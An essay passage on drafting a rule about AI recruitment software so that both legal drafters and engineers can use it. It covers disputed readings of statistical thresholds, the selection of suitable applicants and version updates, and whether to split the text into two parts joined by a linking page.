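In the two files that only the drafter passed, the software had recommended 93 of 100 suitable applicants. The drafter accepted the 93% figure. The engineer calculated a confidence interval from about 86% to 97% and failed both files, because point 5 requires the lower end to reach 90%. The readers agree on the clause's purpose, and a worked example beside point 5 would probably fix the problem.

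In nine of the 12 that only the engineer passed, the provider had left out many applicants on whom the two recruiters disagreed. The engineer thought point 2 allowed this. The drafter thought these were the very people the clause should protect. No example will settle this disagreement, because the readers have different ideas of who is suitable. The full committee has to choose, perhaps by letting a third recruiter decide split cases, and the engineers then have to redo the sample sizes.

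In the other three files, the outcome depended on whether a minor update counts as a version "that changes the recommendations". To settle this, the engineers need to set a numerical threshold, and the drafters need to decide who bears the risk of updates that fall below it. After these revisions, the committee should repeat the exercise with new files and preferably new readers, since the old readers now know what answer the committee wants.

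If every change that helps one group spoils the text for the other, two separate texts may be better, as Bjorken and Drell found when they set out to write one physics textbook for two readerships. Separate texts are likely to be better when some parts need revising more often than others. A test procedure for language models may need updating every few months, while people need to rely on a legal duty for years. Two texts also make sense when the groups need different amounts of detail, or when a merged version would have to be so vague that it ruled nothing out.

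A committee that splits its text risks finishing only the easier part, as the Do Not Track group did. It should therefore write a short linking page alongside the two parts and publish nothing until all three documents are ready. The linking page has to specify which test result counts as evidence for which duty, who decides when the result and the duty conflict, and what happens to the link when either part changes. If the committee can't agree on that page, splitting the text has only postponed the disagreement.
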